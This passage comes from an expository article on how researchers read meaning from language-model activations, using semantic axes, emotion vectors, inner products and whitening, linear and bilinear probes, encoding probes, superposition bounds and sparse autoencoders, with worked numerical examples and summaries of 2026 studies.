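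Part of this result follows from geometry. If two axes have a cosine of 0.3, moving a point one unit along the first moves it 0.3 units along the second. So if the model's answers depend on a word's position along each axis, spillover should be proportional to the cosine. The experiments support the idea that the answers depend on position, which the correlations with human ratings could not establish. They give less reason to think that the model has a separate rule linking beauty to kindness.

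### Dimensions that people chose

The method cannot show that good versus bad is the main dimension of a language model's space, because people chose every scale it analyzes. The researchers behind the 1958 study picked scales that they thought would cover the semantic space as thoroughly as possible, and words that varied a lot on other psychological measures. The later survey added social attributes such as free–unfree. Principal component analysis can only recombine these scales, so it cannot find a dimension that none of them measures even partly.

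The shares of variance also describe only the 32 axes, not the model's activations as a whole. An activation in Llama 3.2 3B has 3,072 coordinates, so 32 axes can span at most about 1% of its dimensions. In the 70B model, which has 8,192 coordinates, the limit is about 0.4%. Far more of the space might encode grammar, the language of a text, or distinctions that have no name. A component that accounts for 45% of the variance among human scales could therefore account for very little of the variance overall.

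The results show that a model trained to predict text reproduces relationships that people report between concepts. Much of this structure may already be present in word statistics. Barenholtz cites earlier studies in which antonym directions in ordinary word embeddings recovered human ratings of size, danger and temperature, and of how pleasant and exciting words are.

### Valence and arousal

Psychologists who study emotion often use two dimensions that resemble Evaluation and Activity. Valence is how pleasant an emotion is, and arousal is how energetic it is. Joy and calm are both pleasant, but joy has higher arousal. Several studies in 2026 looked for these dimensions in language models without building axes from antonyms.

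In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, with twelve stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over all of that emotion's stories, starting from the 50th token, and subtracted the average over the different emotions. They then removed the principal components that accounted for half the variance in emotionally neutral texts, to reduce the influence of features unrelated to emotion.

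Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, applied this procedure to six Gemma 2 models, covering three sizes with and without the later training that makes a model follow instructions. In every model, the first principal component of the emotion vectors followed human ratings of valence, and the second followed ratings of arousal, though less closely. The first component explained 27–32% of the variance and the second 13–14%, similar to Claude's 27% and 14%.

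In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a different method and a much larger test. They made emotion vectors from comments labelled with one of 27 emotions, asked the model to rate the emotion words, and fitted a valence axis and an arousal axis to the model's ratings. They then projected 44,728 English words onto the axes and compared the scores with human ratings. The table gives the correlations with human ratings, using Hollowell's reported figures for Claude.

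| Model | Items | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Emotion vectors | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Six Gemma 2 models | Emotion vectors | 0.71–0.78 | 0.36–0.67 |
| Same models, embeddings only | Emotion vectors | 0.48–0.51 | 0.12–0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Single words, best layer | 0.71 | 0.23 |

Valence is the more robust of the two. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) also found it in the first component of two other models, Apertus 8B and Gemma-4-E4B, where the correlation peaked at 0.72–0.83 depending on the model and the stories.

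For single words, the arousal correlation was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Sun and colleagues suggest that arousal depends on the situation, which an isolated word doesn't supply. Their arousal axis reached a correlation of 0.87 on the 27 emotions themselves, but a fit that combines several components can easily do well on so few items. No single component exceeded 0.54.

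Plotting the 27 emotions on both axes gave a rough circle, like the one psychologists have drawn for human emotions. An emotion's distance from the centre typically differed from the average distance by about a quarter in Llama and by over a third in the larger of two Qwen3 models. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, drew a two-dimensional map of emotions from the activations alone, then rotated and scaled it to compare it with human ratings of 17 emotions. They saw a similar arrangement in nearly all layers of Gemma-2-9B and all but the early layers of Mistral-7B. Goodfire's *Meandering on Manifolds* has a similar plot for Llama 3.1 8B, but it includes only six emotions and the comparison is by eye.

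These studies let the components emerge from the data, which goes some way towards answering the worry about scales that people chose. But people still chose to study emotions. Each vector is a difference between stories about one emotion and stories about others, so the first component is the main way in which emotions differ from each other. It says nothing about how important valence is in the model's activations generally, especially as the procedure first removes the strongest components of neutral text. (Sofroniew and colleagues report that their findings hold qualitatively without this step.)

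Word statistics again account for a good part of the result. Hollowell found a moderate correlation with valence using only the embeddings, before any layer had run. Barenholtz tested averaged word vectors on stories about twelve emotions that did not name the emotion. When comparing a story about a given emotion with a story about another, the vectors scored the correct story higher 84–88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Stories about grief share a vocabulary even when the word "grief" never appears. Arousal may be a better test of what the layers add, since the embeddings had no significant correlation with it in any of the six Gemma models.

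### Angles depend on the inner product

Cosines and principal components both depend on the choice of inner product. The ordinary dot product gives every coordinate the same weight, but other inner products can weight coordinates differently.

The activations (3, 1) and (−1, 3) are at a right angle. Doubling the second coordinate of each gives (3, 2) and (−1, 6), and the cosine of the angle between them rises from 0 to 9/√481, or about 0.41. No information is lost, since halving the coordinate restores the original points. The model's predictions can also stay the same if the output vectors are rescaled to compensate. In the earlier toy example, the two tokens had output vectors (2, 2) and (−1, 3). Halving their second coordinates gives (2, 1) and (−1, 1.5), and their dot products with the first activation, now (3, 2), are still 8 and 0. Two versions of a model can therefore make identical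 predictions even though activations that are perpendicular in one are not perpendicular in the other.

One can describe the same freedom without moving any points. A general inner product has the form

⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀMy,

where M is a symmetric matrix that makes every nonzero vector's product with itself positive. The ordinary dot product uses the identity matrix. Giving the second coordinate a weight of 4 yields 3·(−1) + 4·(1·3) = 9 for the two original activations, the same as stretching them first. To say that two semantic axes are nearly perpendicular, one has to choose M, and most researchers choose the identity without comment.

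### Whitening

In 2023, Park, Choe and Veitch proposed making concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's gender and its capitalisation, perpendicular, so that changing one would not change the other. To do this, they whitened the model's output vectors by multiplying them by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of those vectors. Whitening makes the variance the same in every direction. If two uncorrelated coordinates had variances of 9 and 1, whitening would divide the first by 3.

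Whitening also has the advantage of undoing a stretch applied to all the vectors, because the stretch changes their covariance too. In the example above, doubling the second coordinate would quadruple its variance, and whitening would then halve the coordinate. Whitened cosines therefore don't depend on the arbitrary choice of how to scale the coordinates, though they do depend on which vectors one uses to calculate the covariance.

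When Kozlowski and colleagues whitened the embeddings, the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20%. They argue that the overlap between axes carries meaning. People associate softness with kindness, so a transformation that separates the two discards information about how people use the words.

This is a good reason not to whiten when the aim is to predict human ratings. It doesn't settle which inner product best describes the model, because the model wasn't built to agree with people. Kozlowski and colleagues accept that whitening reduces off-target effects, as intended.

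Perpendicular concepts are also weak evidence for whitening. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) cites an objection by Golechha and colleagues that directions in high-dimensional spaces tend to be nearly perpendicular anyway, and that whitening itself can make them so. In 1,000 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.03. So finding that gender and capitalisation are nearly perpendicular after whitening may reveal little about what the model has learned.

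### Measuring distance by predictions

Another approach is to let the model's output decide which activations are close. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, propose that two activations should count as close if they lead to similar probabilities for the next token. They measure the difference between two sets of probabilities P and Q with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

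D(P‖Q) = Σ_v P(v) log( P(v) / Q(v) ),

which is 0 when the two are identical. For a small step δ from an activation h, it is approximately

½ δᵀ Cov(u | h) δ,

where Cov(u | h) is the covariance of the output vectors, weighted by the probabilities that the model gives at h. The covariance plays the role of M, but it changes from point to point, so no single stretch of the space can make ordinary angles correct everywhere.

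In the toy model, a step of (1, 3) from (3, 1) leads to (4, 4), where the dot products are 16 and 8. The difference between them is still 8, so the probabilities stay the same, and by this measure the distance between the two activations is zero. The effect of other steps depends on where they start. A step that raises the difference by 1 increases the first token's probability from 50% to 73% if the two tokens are equally likely at first, but only from 99.97% to 99.99% if the difference is already 8.

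Even the idea of a midpoint becomes ambiguous. Park and colleagues took two contexts, one of which made "Paris" likely and the other "Berlin". Halfway along the straight line between their activations, both names became less likely, and words that suited both contexts, such as "the", became more likely. A second kind of midpoint uses the average output vector,

φ(h) = Σ_v P(v | h) u_v,

as the coordinates instead of h. Halfway between the two values of φ, the model's probabilities are a mixture of the original two, in which both names remain possible.

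The distinction also affects attempts to change one concept without changing others. Park and colleagues tried to make Gemma-3-4B switch from plain verbs to third-person forms. When they added a direction to the activation in the usual way, some probability went to unrelated words such as "to". Adding the direction to φ instead moved probability more directly from "maintain" to "maintains". They prove that this method reaches a given score on a probe with the smallest possible KL divergence from the original prediction. It is also guaranteed to disturb other concepts as little as possible, but only if the probe captures the concept perfectly and the probabilities separate neatly into the concept and everything else.

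They also criticise the 2023 inner product. It was designed to keep certain differences between tokens' dot products fixed, such as the difference between "king" and "King" when gender changes. But the probabilities of "king" and "King" can still both fall if "queen" becomes much more likely, because the probabilities of all tokens must add up to 1.

So far the proposal applies directly only where vectors determine probabilities through the softmax formula, and the experiments use the last layer. Kozlowski and Boutyline's semantic axes come from much earlier layers, where nobody can yet derive the right geometry from the output formula.

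### Which results survive a change of coordinates

Yao and colleagues don't recommend any one inner product. They want researchers to state which changes of coordinates they regard as mere changes of description, and to claim only what stays the same under those changes. In mathematics, such a collection of changes is a group, and the rule for how it transforms each object is a group action. They sort common measures by the largest collection of changes that leaves each one intact:

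| Change of coordinates | Examples of what survives |
|---|---|
| Any reversible stretch, rotation or shift | Number of independent directions; canonical correlations |
| Rotation, shift and equal scaling in all directions | Cosines between directions; leading principal components; nearest neighbours |
| Rotation and shift only | Lengths and distances; size of a steering step |

Only some of the steps used with semantic axes need an inner product. Subtracting antonyms and averaging the differences does not, because stretching the space stretches the axis with it. Scaling each difference to length 1, as Kozlowski and colleagues did in 2025, does need one, as do scoring words by their cosine with the axis and taking principal components. Canonical correlations themselves don't change when the space is stretched, but the team calculated those of 2026 from leading principal components, which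 do change.

Stretching the space also changes axes and probes differently. An axis is a displacement from one point to another, so doubling the second coordinate of the space turns an axis (1, 1) into (1, 2). A probe's weights multiply the coordinates, so a probe with weights (1, 1) needs its second weight halved, to (1, 0.5), to give the same readings. The cosine between the two falls from 1 to 0.8. Comparing a probe with a semantic axis by their cosine therefore depends on the choice of inner product, even if both were found correctly.

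How much the vectors can be changed without affecting the model's output depends on where they are in the model. Attention compares a "query" vector from one position with "key" vectors from others by taking dot products. Stretching all the queries along one direction and shrinking the keys to match leaves every output the same but can change the angles between keys, so those angles don't reflect what the model computes. Yao and colleagues mention a method that saves memory by discarding keys according to their cosines. With this method, two versions of a model that had identical outputs could discard different tokens.

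This particular freedom doesn't affect the residual stream, where Kozlowski and Boutyline measured their axes. The rescaling step between layers depends on an activation's length, so a model couldn't in general compensate for an arbitrary stretch there. Ordinary angles are therefore better justified in the residual stream than inside attention, although that alone doesn't make them the right measure.

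One could object that training produces one particular set of numbers, so the angles in it are simply facts about that model. Yao and colleagues agree, but a researcher who wants to make a more general claim must then show that the angles stay the same when the model is retrained from a different random start. The spillover experiments offer a different kind of support, since ordinary cosines predicted how the models' answers changed. Researchers could test the choice of inner product empirically by checking whether whitened cosines predict the same changes better or worse.

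## Probes: training a reader for a chosen property

Researchers compute a semantic axis from a handful of antonym pairs. If they have hundreds of labelled examples, they can instead fit a linear probe, which finds the direction that best predicts the labels. Linear probes are the most common tool for testing whether a property is decodable.

### Fitting a probe

The simplest case is a property that is either present or absent. From an activation h, a linear probe calculates the score

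s = w·h + b

and converts it to a probability, p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)). The weights w contain one number for each coordinate of h, and b is an offset. If the score is above 0, the probe predicts that the property is present. For the toy activations (3, 1), (2, 2) and (−1, 3), a probe with weights (1, 1) and an offset of −3 gives scores of 1, 1 and −1, or probabilities of 73%, 73% and 27%. With several classes, the probe has separate weights for each and picks the class with the highest score. For a quantity such as latitude, the score itself is the prediction.

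To fit a probe, researchers label a set of texts, run the model on them, and record the activations at one layer, either at a chosen token or averaged over all tokens. They then adjust w and b to predict the labels on part of the data, leaving the model unchanged, and measure accuracy on the rest. Repeating this for every layer shows where the property is easiest to read, and repeating it for successive training checkpoints shows when it became readable.

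### Linear and nonlinear probes

A linear probe divides the space with a flat boundary, so it cannot detect some properties. Suppose a property is present at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but absent at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A linear probe would have to give the first two points positive scores. Adding those scores cancels the weights and leaves 2b, where b is the probe's constant term, so b would have to be positive. The other two points need negative scores, so by the same argument b would have to be negative. No linear probe can therefore classify all four points correctly. A nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network, can do so by checking whether the two coordinates have the same sign. Linear probes had the same difficulty with the colours of the Othello stones.

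A nonlinear probe can find information in more arrangements than a linear probe can, so its failure is better evidence that the information is absent. Its success is weaker evidence that the model computed the property, because the probe may have computed it instead. For example, a large enough network could work out a sentence's grammar from an activation that merely preserved the words. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the coordinates, so when it succeeds, the property lies along a direction, and any part of the model that takes dot products could read it in one step. Researchers can also remove or amplify the direction given by the fitted weights to test whether the model uses it.

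Relations between two words need a little more than a linear probe. Given the vectors of both words side by side, a linear probe adds a contribution from the first word to a contribution from the second. It can learn that "animal" is often the more general word in a pair, but not that "animal" suits "dog" and doesn't suit "table". Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, use a bilinear probe instead, which scores each relation r between words with vectors x and y as

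z_r = xᵀ W_r y,

where W_r is a matrix that the probe learns. For any fixed first word, W_rᵀx is a direction, and the probe is linear in the second word. The direction can be different for "dog" and for "table".

### Memorised words

Held-out examples don't protect against memorisation if they contain the same words as the training examples. Cao and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which Ravichander and others tested BERT, an early Google language model that fills in missing words. Their probe had to tell whether the second word in a pair was a hypernym (a more general term) of the first, as "animal" is of "dog". Accuracy was above 90% when the first word had appeared in the probe's training data. It fell below 60%, close to guessing, when both words were new, because the probe had mostly learned facts about particular words.

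Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in 2019, called a control task. Researchers give every word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs, and train the same kind of probe to predict it. Since nothing about the language determines these labels, the probe can only do well by recognising words it has already seen. Its selectivity is

selectivity = score on the real task − score on the control task.

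Suppose a nonlinear probe identifies parts of speech with 96% accuracy and random labels with 90%, while a linear probe scores 94% and 65%. The nonlinear probe is slightly more accurate on parts of speech, but its selectivity is only 6 points, compared with 29 for the linear probe. Its accuracy is weaker evidence about the model, because a probe that can memorise so well might score highly on almost any labelling of words.

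Another remedy is to keep all forms of a word on the same side of the split between training and test data, so that memorised labels don't help in the test. Cao and colleagues do this, and also subtract the score of a probe trained on random vectors. Unlike Hewitt and Liang's baseline, this score shows how well a probe can do just by knowing how common each answer is.

### Synonyms, opposites and categories

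Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, also used different words for training and testing. They took 1,000 word pairs for each of four relations from WordNet, a hand-made database of English word meanings, and added 1,000 unrelated pairs. They placed each pair in three neutral prompts, such as "The word A relates to B", averaged the activations over the prompt and fitted a linear probe to choose among the five classes. The table shows accuracy averaged over all layers, where guessing would give 20%.

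| Relation of B to A | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym (happy → joyful) | 46% | 50% | 72% |
| Antonym (happy → sad) | 65% | 68% | 91% |
| Hypernym (dog → animal) | 50% | 52% | 66% |
| Hyponym (dog → beagle) | 55% | 59% | 80% |
| Unrelated (dog → table) | 49% | 62% | 86% |

Accuracy rose with model size, and antonyms were the easiest relation in all three models. Diera and Scherp describe synonyms as the hardest throughout, but in Llama the average accuracy was lower for hypernyms, and at the best layer the two relations were nearly equal. The probes also detected differences that cosine similarity did not. In the middle layers, cosine similarity hardly distinguished synonyms from antonyms in any model, presumably because words like "happy" and "sad" occur in similar contexts.

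Other tests give reason for caution. Swapping the two words in a prompt should turn a hypernym pair into a hyponym pair, and vice versa. When the team tried this with Llama, accuracy at the best layer fell from 88% to 81% for pairs that had been hypernyms and from 89% to 65% for pairs that had been hyponyms. They interpret the uneven drop as a bias in how models represent hierarchies, but a probe that favored one label in unclear cases could produce the same pattern. Changing the prompt to "A occurs with B" lowered Llama's average accuracy by 25 percentage points, so the directions partly depended on the wording. The team also altered activations, but they measured the effect only on the probe and not on the model's output, so this test doesn't show whether the model uses these directions.

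Cao and colleagues got much lower scores from the same Llama model. They used nouns from a corpus in which people had marked the sense of each word, and also tested part-whole relations. Their measure, F1, is high only if the probe finds most pairs in a relation and rarely assigns other pairs to it. After they subtracted the random baseline, Llama scored 0.25 for hypernyms, 0.22 for hyponyms, 0.15 for antonyms and 0.10 for synonyms. Fixed word embeddings did about as well as Llama on antonyms, at 0.16.

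The difference in measures explains some of this gap, but the placement of the words probably matters too. Diera and Scherp put both words in one prompt, so the model's attention could compare them before the probe read the result. Cao and colleagues took the words from separate sentences, so the probe had to find the relation between two vectors the model had produced independently. A model may be able to identify two words as opposites when they appear together, even if it doesn't store every pair of opposites in the same arrangement.

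The bilinear probes also had trouble with the logic of the relations. If "bird" is a hypernym of "robin", then "robin" should be a hyponym of "bird". In Llama, the share of hypernym pairs that the probe got right in both orders was only 0.18 above the random baseline. Another test was whether a probe trained on direct links, such as robin–bird and bird–animal, could recognise the indirect link robin–animal. The score stayed above 0.10 for pairs up to six steps apart and fell below the baseline at nine.

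Cao and colleagues regard the poor result for synonyms as possible evidence against the distributional hypothesis, since Harris expected synonyms to have nearly the same environments. If synonyms were reliably the closest words, the probe could have found them, because setting W_r to the identity matrix makes its score an ordinary dot product. But antonyms and hypernyms also share many environments, so closeness alone need not single out synonyms. The main results also come from the last layer, where activations are used to predict the next token and may no longer represent the current word's meaning clearly. The finding is therefore stronger evidence against simple geometric tests for synonymy than against Harris's hypothesis.

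### Hierarchies

Hypernyms form chains, as places do. Osaka is in Japan, which is in Eastern Asia, which is in Asia. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, looked for such chains in four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, across five domains: places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics.

They started from the model's calculation instead of fitting directions to labels. To continue the prompt "Osaka is part of", a model has to go from an activation for "Osaka" to one for "Japan". They approximated this step with a linear map, Ws + b, where s is the activation for "Osaka". They obtained W by measuring how small changes in s affect the result and averaging over many examples. Running the map backwards from "Japan" gives a direction that the activations of places in Japan should share. To classify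 a new place, they took the dot product of its activation with each parent's direction and chose the parent with the largest result.

In Llama 3.1 8B, this method found the right parent for 68% of places, 52% of research topics, 89% of people, 93% of organisations and 72% of organisms. The team fitted the maps on some branches of each hierarchy and tested them on others. For places, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. They included only facts that the model had got right in a quiz, so the figures describe how the model represents facts it can recall.

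The method worked best when the team restricted the reversed map to 150–250 dimensions, in models with roughly 3,000 to 5,000. These dimensions were largely different for each domain. When the team used the directions from one domain's map to change the model's answers in another domain, they had far less success than within the original domain, and for some pairs they almost always failed. The map could often still identify parents in the other domain, so that test alone would have suggested a shared subspace.

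Sakata and colleagues also found that the domains have similar internal structure. They compared the shapes formed by the parents' directions with a topological method, which doesn't require matching items across domains, such as a city to an animal. The distances between domains were typically 0.3–2.5, compared with about 4.3 between a domain and nouns drawn from ordinary text. But the domain points were averages that had passed through the fitted maps, while the nouns were raw activations, so some of the similarity could come from the processing.

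### Concept lattices

In a tree, each item has only one parent, so an eagle can't sit directly under both "bird" and "predator". *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) therefore describes concepts by their attributes, using a mathematical theory called formal concept analysis. Suppose doves fly, wolves hunt and eagles do both. The concept "things that fly" covers doves and eagles, "things that hunt" covers wolves and eagles, and requiring both attributes leaves only eagles. More attributes mean fewer members, which orders the concepts. This order is a lattice, because any two concepts have a broadest concept that falls under both and a narrowest concept that covers both.

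Linear probes provide the link to geometry. Each attribute m has a direction d_m and a threshold τ_m, and an object with vector v has the attribute if

v·d_m ≥ τ_m.

This condition cuts the space in two. A concept with several attributes is the region where the corresponding halves overlap.

Xiong tested the idea on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using animals, plants, foods, events and mental concepts from WordNet. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes recovered attributes with an F1 score of 82.5% for animals and 71.5% for events, while random directions scored 45–49%. Xiong then predicted which animal concepts fall under which others by checking whether one concept scores highly on the attributes that matter most for the other. The predictions had an F1 score of 77.1%, compared with 47.3% for random directions.

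Xiong proves that such directions and thresholds produce a lattice. But every table of objects and attributes produces one, even a table filled in at random, so the evidence must be how well the lattice matches an outside standard. For the attributes, that standard was another language model, GPT-4o, which chose them and labelled the objects. WordNet is a more independent check on which concepts fall under others. Xiong's examples of combined concepts are less convincing. The top results for the overlap of "horse" and "zebra" include "pony" and "stallion", neither of which is a zebra.

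### Reading a correlated property

A probe that works on new words may still be reading the wrong property. Restaurants with good food often have good service too, so a probe for praise of the service might rely partly on praise of the food. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows with a simple example why accuracy cannot reveal this. Let T be 1 if a review praises the service and 0 if it criticises it, and let N record the same for the food. One probe outputs T, and the other outputs T + αN, where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.7, the scores are:

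| Service | Food | T | T + 0.7N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 1 | 1.7 |
| Good | Bad | 1 | 1.0 |
| Bad | Good | 0 | 0.7 |
| Bad | Bad | 0 | 0 |

Both probes score every review with good service above every review with bad service, so both have a perfect AUROC (the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one). But rewriting only the comments about food moves the second probe's score by 0.7. If food and service are unrelated in the test data, the average gap between good and bad service is 1, so this shift is 70% of the gap.

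Klein measured this effect in four settings, using Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each setting and model, Klein compared 70 standard linear probes, fitted at different layers and with different methods. In the training data, the target and the unwanted property (the "nuisance") agreed 90% of the time. Klein then ran the probes on pairs of texts edited to differ only in the nuisance. Crowd workers wrote the restaurant edits, and a language model wrote the others. Klein used two further judgements by language models to screen out edits that seemed to change more than intended.

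The table shows how far these edits moved the score, as a fraction of the gap between the target classes. It includes only probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's.

| Target | Nuisance | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service in restaurant reviews | Food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse in biographies | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative Amazon reviews | Negation ("not", "never") | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
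| Negative Amazon reviews | First person ("I", "my") | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

With Qwen, editing the food comments moved all the equally accurate "service" scores more than halfway to the other class. Choosing the most accurate probe wouldn't reliably reduce this effect, because the rank correlation between accuracy and sensitivity to the nuisance ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 across settings.

Most of the problem came from the probes' training data. In ordinary Amazon reviews, people use the first person about equally often in positive and negative reviews. Once Klein created a correlation in the training data, the probes picked up the first person at least as much as negation, which is naturally more common in negative reviews. When the target and nuisance were unrelated in training, the average effect of the edits largely disappeared for the biographies and Amazon reviews.

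It did not disappear entirely for the restaurants, partly because the directions for food and service overlap, with cosines of 0.65–0.83. A probe that takes the difference between the average activations of the two classes has this overlap even when the data is balanced. Semantic axes are also averages of differences, so a word's score on a soft–hard axis may partly reflect how kind it seems.

Klein tested two further remedies, which need labels for the nuisance but no edited texts. The first is to choose the probe that does best on texts where target and nuisance disagree, such as reviews that praise the service and criticise the food. For the restaurant reviews in Qwen, this reduced the average effect of a food edit from 0.69 to 0.54 and lowered AUROC by 0.012. The second is to remove the nuisance's direction from the activations before fitting the probe. When the candidates included probes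 fitted this way, the average effect of a food edit fell to 0.34, and the effect of gender in the biographies fell from 0.22 to 0.03.

Klein concludes only that decodability is not a reliable guide to whether a score ignores a particular nuisance. Researchers who claim to measure a concept should name likely nuisances and test for them, but passing those tests doesn't validate the measurement, because other nuisances may remain. The experiments cover only linear probes, and they test what in the text affects a score, not what the model does with it. The size of the restaurant effect depends on which edits one accepts, although the ranking of the probes hardly changed.

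### Predicting activations from properties

A grammar probe has a similar problem. Many words nearly always belong to the same part of speech, so the probe can label them correctly just by identifying the word. Hewitt and Liang's control task would show whether a probe can memorise arbitrary labels, but not whether a more selective probe still infers the part of speech from the word's identity.

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, address this with an encoding probe, which reverses the usual direction and predicts activations from properties. They fit a linear regression that uses all the properties on their list at once, and measure the unexplained variance,

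UV = SS_res / SS_tot = 1 − R²,

where SS_res is the sum of the squared prediction errors and SS_tot is the sum of the squared distances from the average activation. They then leave out one set of properties and fit the regression again. If UV rises, that set explained something about the activations that the others could not.

In BERT, UV rose when Shen and colleagues left grammatical properties out of the regression but kept information about the words. It rose more when they left out the words and kept the grammar. They conclude that BERT represents grammar beyond what word identity explains. This is reasonable, but they represented words by fixed embeddings, and the grammatical labels could have supplied information about the words that these embeddings lacked.

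The method can also compare properties whose probe accuracies are not on a common scale. In wav2vec2, a model that processes recorded speech, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. Yet the speech sounds contributed more than the speaker's identity to the regression's predictions of the activations. After the model was trained further to recognise speakers, the regression detected almost nothing except speaker identity in the top layers, although an ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds from them with some success.

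A property can be easy to decode and still account for almost none of the variance in the activations. Suppose an activation has the coordinates (10s, 0.1p), where s represents the speaker and p the speech sound. The two are independent, and each is equally likely to be 1 or −1. A linear probe can decode p perfectly from the second coordinate, even though p accounts for only 0.01% of the variance. Multiplying that coordinate by 100 raises p's share to half the variance but leaves p just as easy to decode. The contributions measured by an encoding probe therefore depend on the scale of the coordinates, much as cosines do.

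Shen and colleagues add that the contributions depend on how richly the researchers describe each property. Like an ordinary probe, an encoding probe finds only associations, and it can test only the properties that someone thought to include.

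## Finding dimensions without naming them in advance

Semantic axes and probes require someone to choose the property first. Principal component analysis doesn't, but it finds at most as many components as the space has coordinates, so it can't give each feature its own component if the model represents more features than that. Researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders, which look for a much larger set of directions. This method relies on a hypothesis about how so many features could fit into one activation.

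### More features than coordinates

In superposition, features outnumber coordinates, so their directions can't all be perpendicular. For example, three features can share two coordinates if their directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), each 120° from the others. When only the first is present, the activation is (1, 0), and its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The positive one shows which feature is present. When the first two are present, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the positive ones still show which features are present. But when all three are present, they cancel out and leave (0, 0), the same as when none is. Superposition therefore works only if few features are present at once. This seems plausible for text, since most passages have nothing to do with any particular topic, such as chess.

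Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, asked how many coordinates, d, a model needs for m features if at most k are present at once. They treat storing and reading as separate problems. Storage is linear if the activation is a sum

h = Σ_j z_j a_j,

where z_j is the value of feature j and a_j is its direction. Reading is linear if each feature i has a vector b_i whose dot product with h is within a small error ε of z_i. Putting the two together gives

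b_i·h = z_i (b_i·a_i) + Σ_{j≠i} z_j (b_i·a_j).

The first term should be close to z_i, and the rest is interference from other features.

Older results from compressed sensing show that d proportional to k log(m/k) is enough if any algorithm may do the reading. For linear reading, Garg and colleagues prove that k² log m is enough and that at least (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary, up to constants that depend on ε. Because m appears only inside a logarithm, doubling the number of coordinates roughly squares the number of features that fit. The number of coordinates needed grows much faster with k, the number of features present at once. Doubling k roughly doubles the coordinates needed for unrestricted reading and roughly quadruples them for linear reading.

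These bounds support the possibility of superposition, but they don't show that training produces it. Without the constants, nobody can use them to count the features in a particular model.

The two sets of vectors, a and b, can also differ. Suppose a model stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1), which have a cosine of 0.71. Reading "cat" with (1, −1) and "happy" with (0, 1) gives no interference. A text about a happy cat has the activation (2, 1), and both readings are 1. The model can therefore store features in directions that aren't perpendicular, as long as each feature's reading vector is nearly perpendicular to the directions in which the model stores the others. "The direction of a feature" can thus mean either the direction in which the model stores it or the direction of its reading vector.

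### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the individual features from their sum. Its encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list of numbers, z, most of which are 0:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc).

The function f sets small or negative values to 0. Researchers call each position in z a latent. The decoder then reconstructs the activation from the latents that are active:

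ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each column of W_dec is the dictionary direction of one latent, so ĥ is a weighted sum of a few of these directions plus a fixed offset. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ_j |z_j|

over a large number of activations. The first part penalises errors in the reconstruction, the second penalises using many latents, and λ sets the balance.

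Suppose that the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The activation (3, 3) is 3 times the first direction plus 3 times the second, which gives a penalty of 6λ. It is also 4.24 times the third, which gives a penalty of only 4.24λ. Both reconstructions are exact, so the loss is lower with the single direction. The dictionary changes during training, and a combination that occurs often can get its own direction. The loss doesn't measure meaning, so the method rests on the assumption that the description with the lowest loss will use the model's own features.

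Some newer designs control sparsity more directly. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest latents for each activation. BatchTopK does the same across a batch, so some activations can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. The dictionaries are large. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 directions for Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 coordinates, with 80 to 320 directions active at a time.

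Because there are so many latents, researchers usually have a language model name them. Korznikov and colleagues collected up to 15 of the passages that activated a latent most strongly and asked GPT-4o-mini to describe briefly what they had in common. They then gave a second copy of the model this description, along with 50 passages that activated the latent and 50 that did not, and asked it to tell the two groups apart. The latent's interpretability score is the second copy's accuracy, which would be 0.5 if it guessed at random.

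Describing the latents still depends on human vocabulary. A latent for a concept that has no name would be hard to describe and would probably get a low score. A high score means only that the description predicts when the latent is active, not that the model uses the concept.

In early work on small transformers, researchers found latents for DNA sequences and legal terminology. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. When they increased its value, the model produced text related to the bridge.

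### Interpretable latents from random networks

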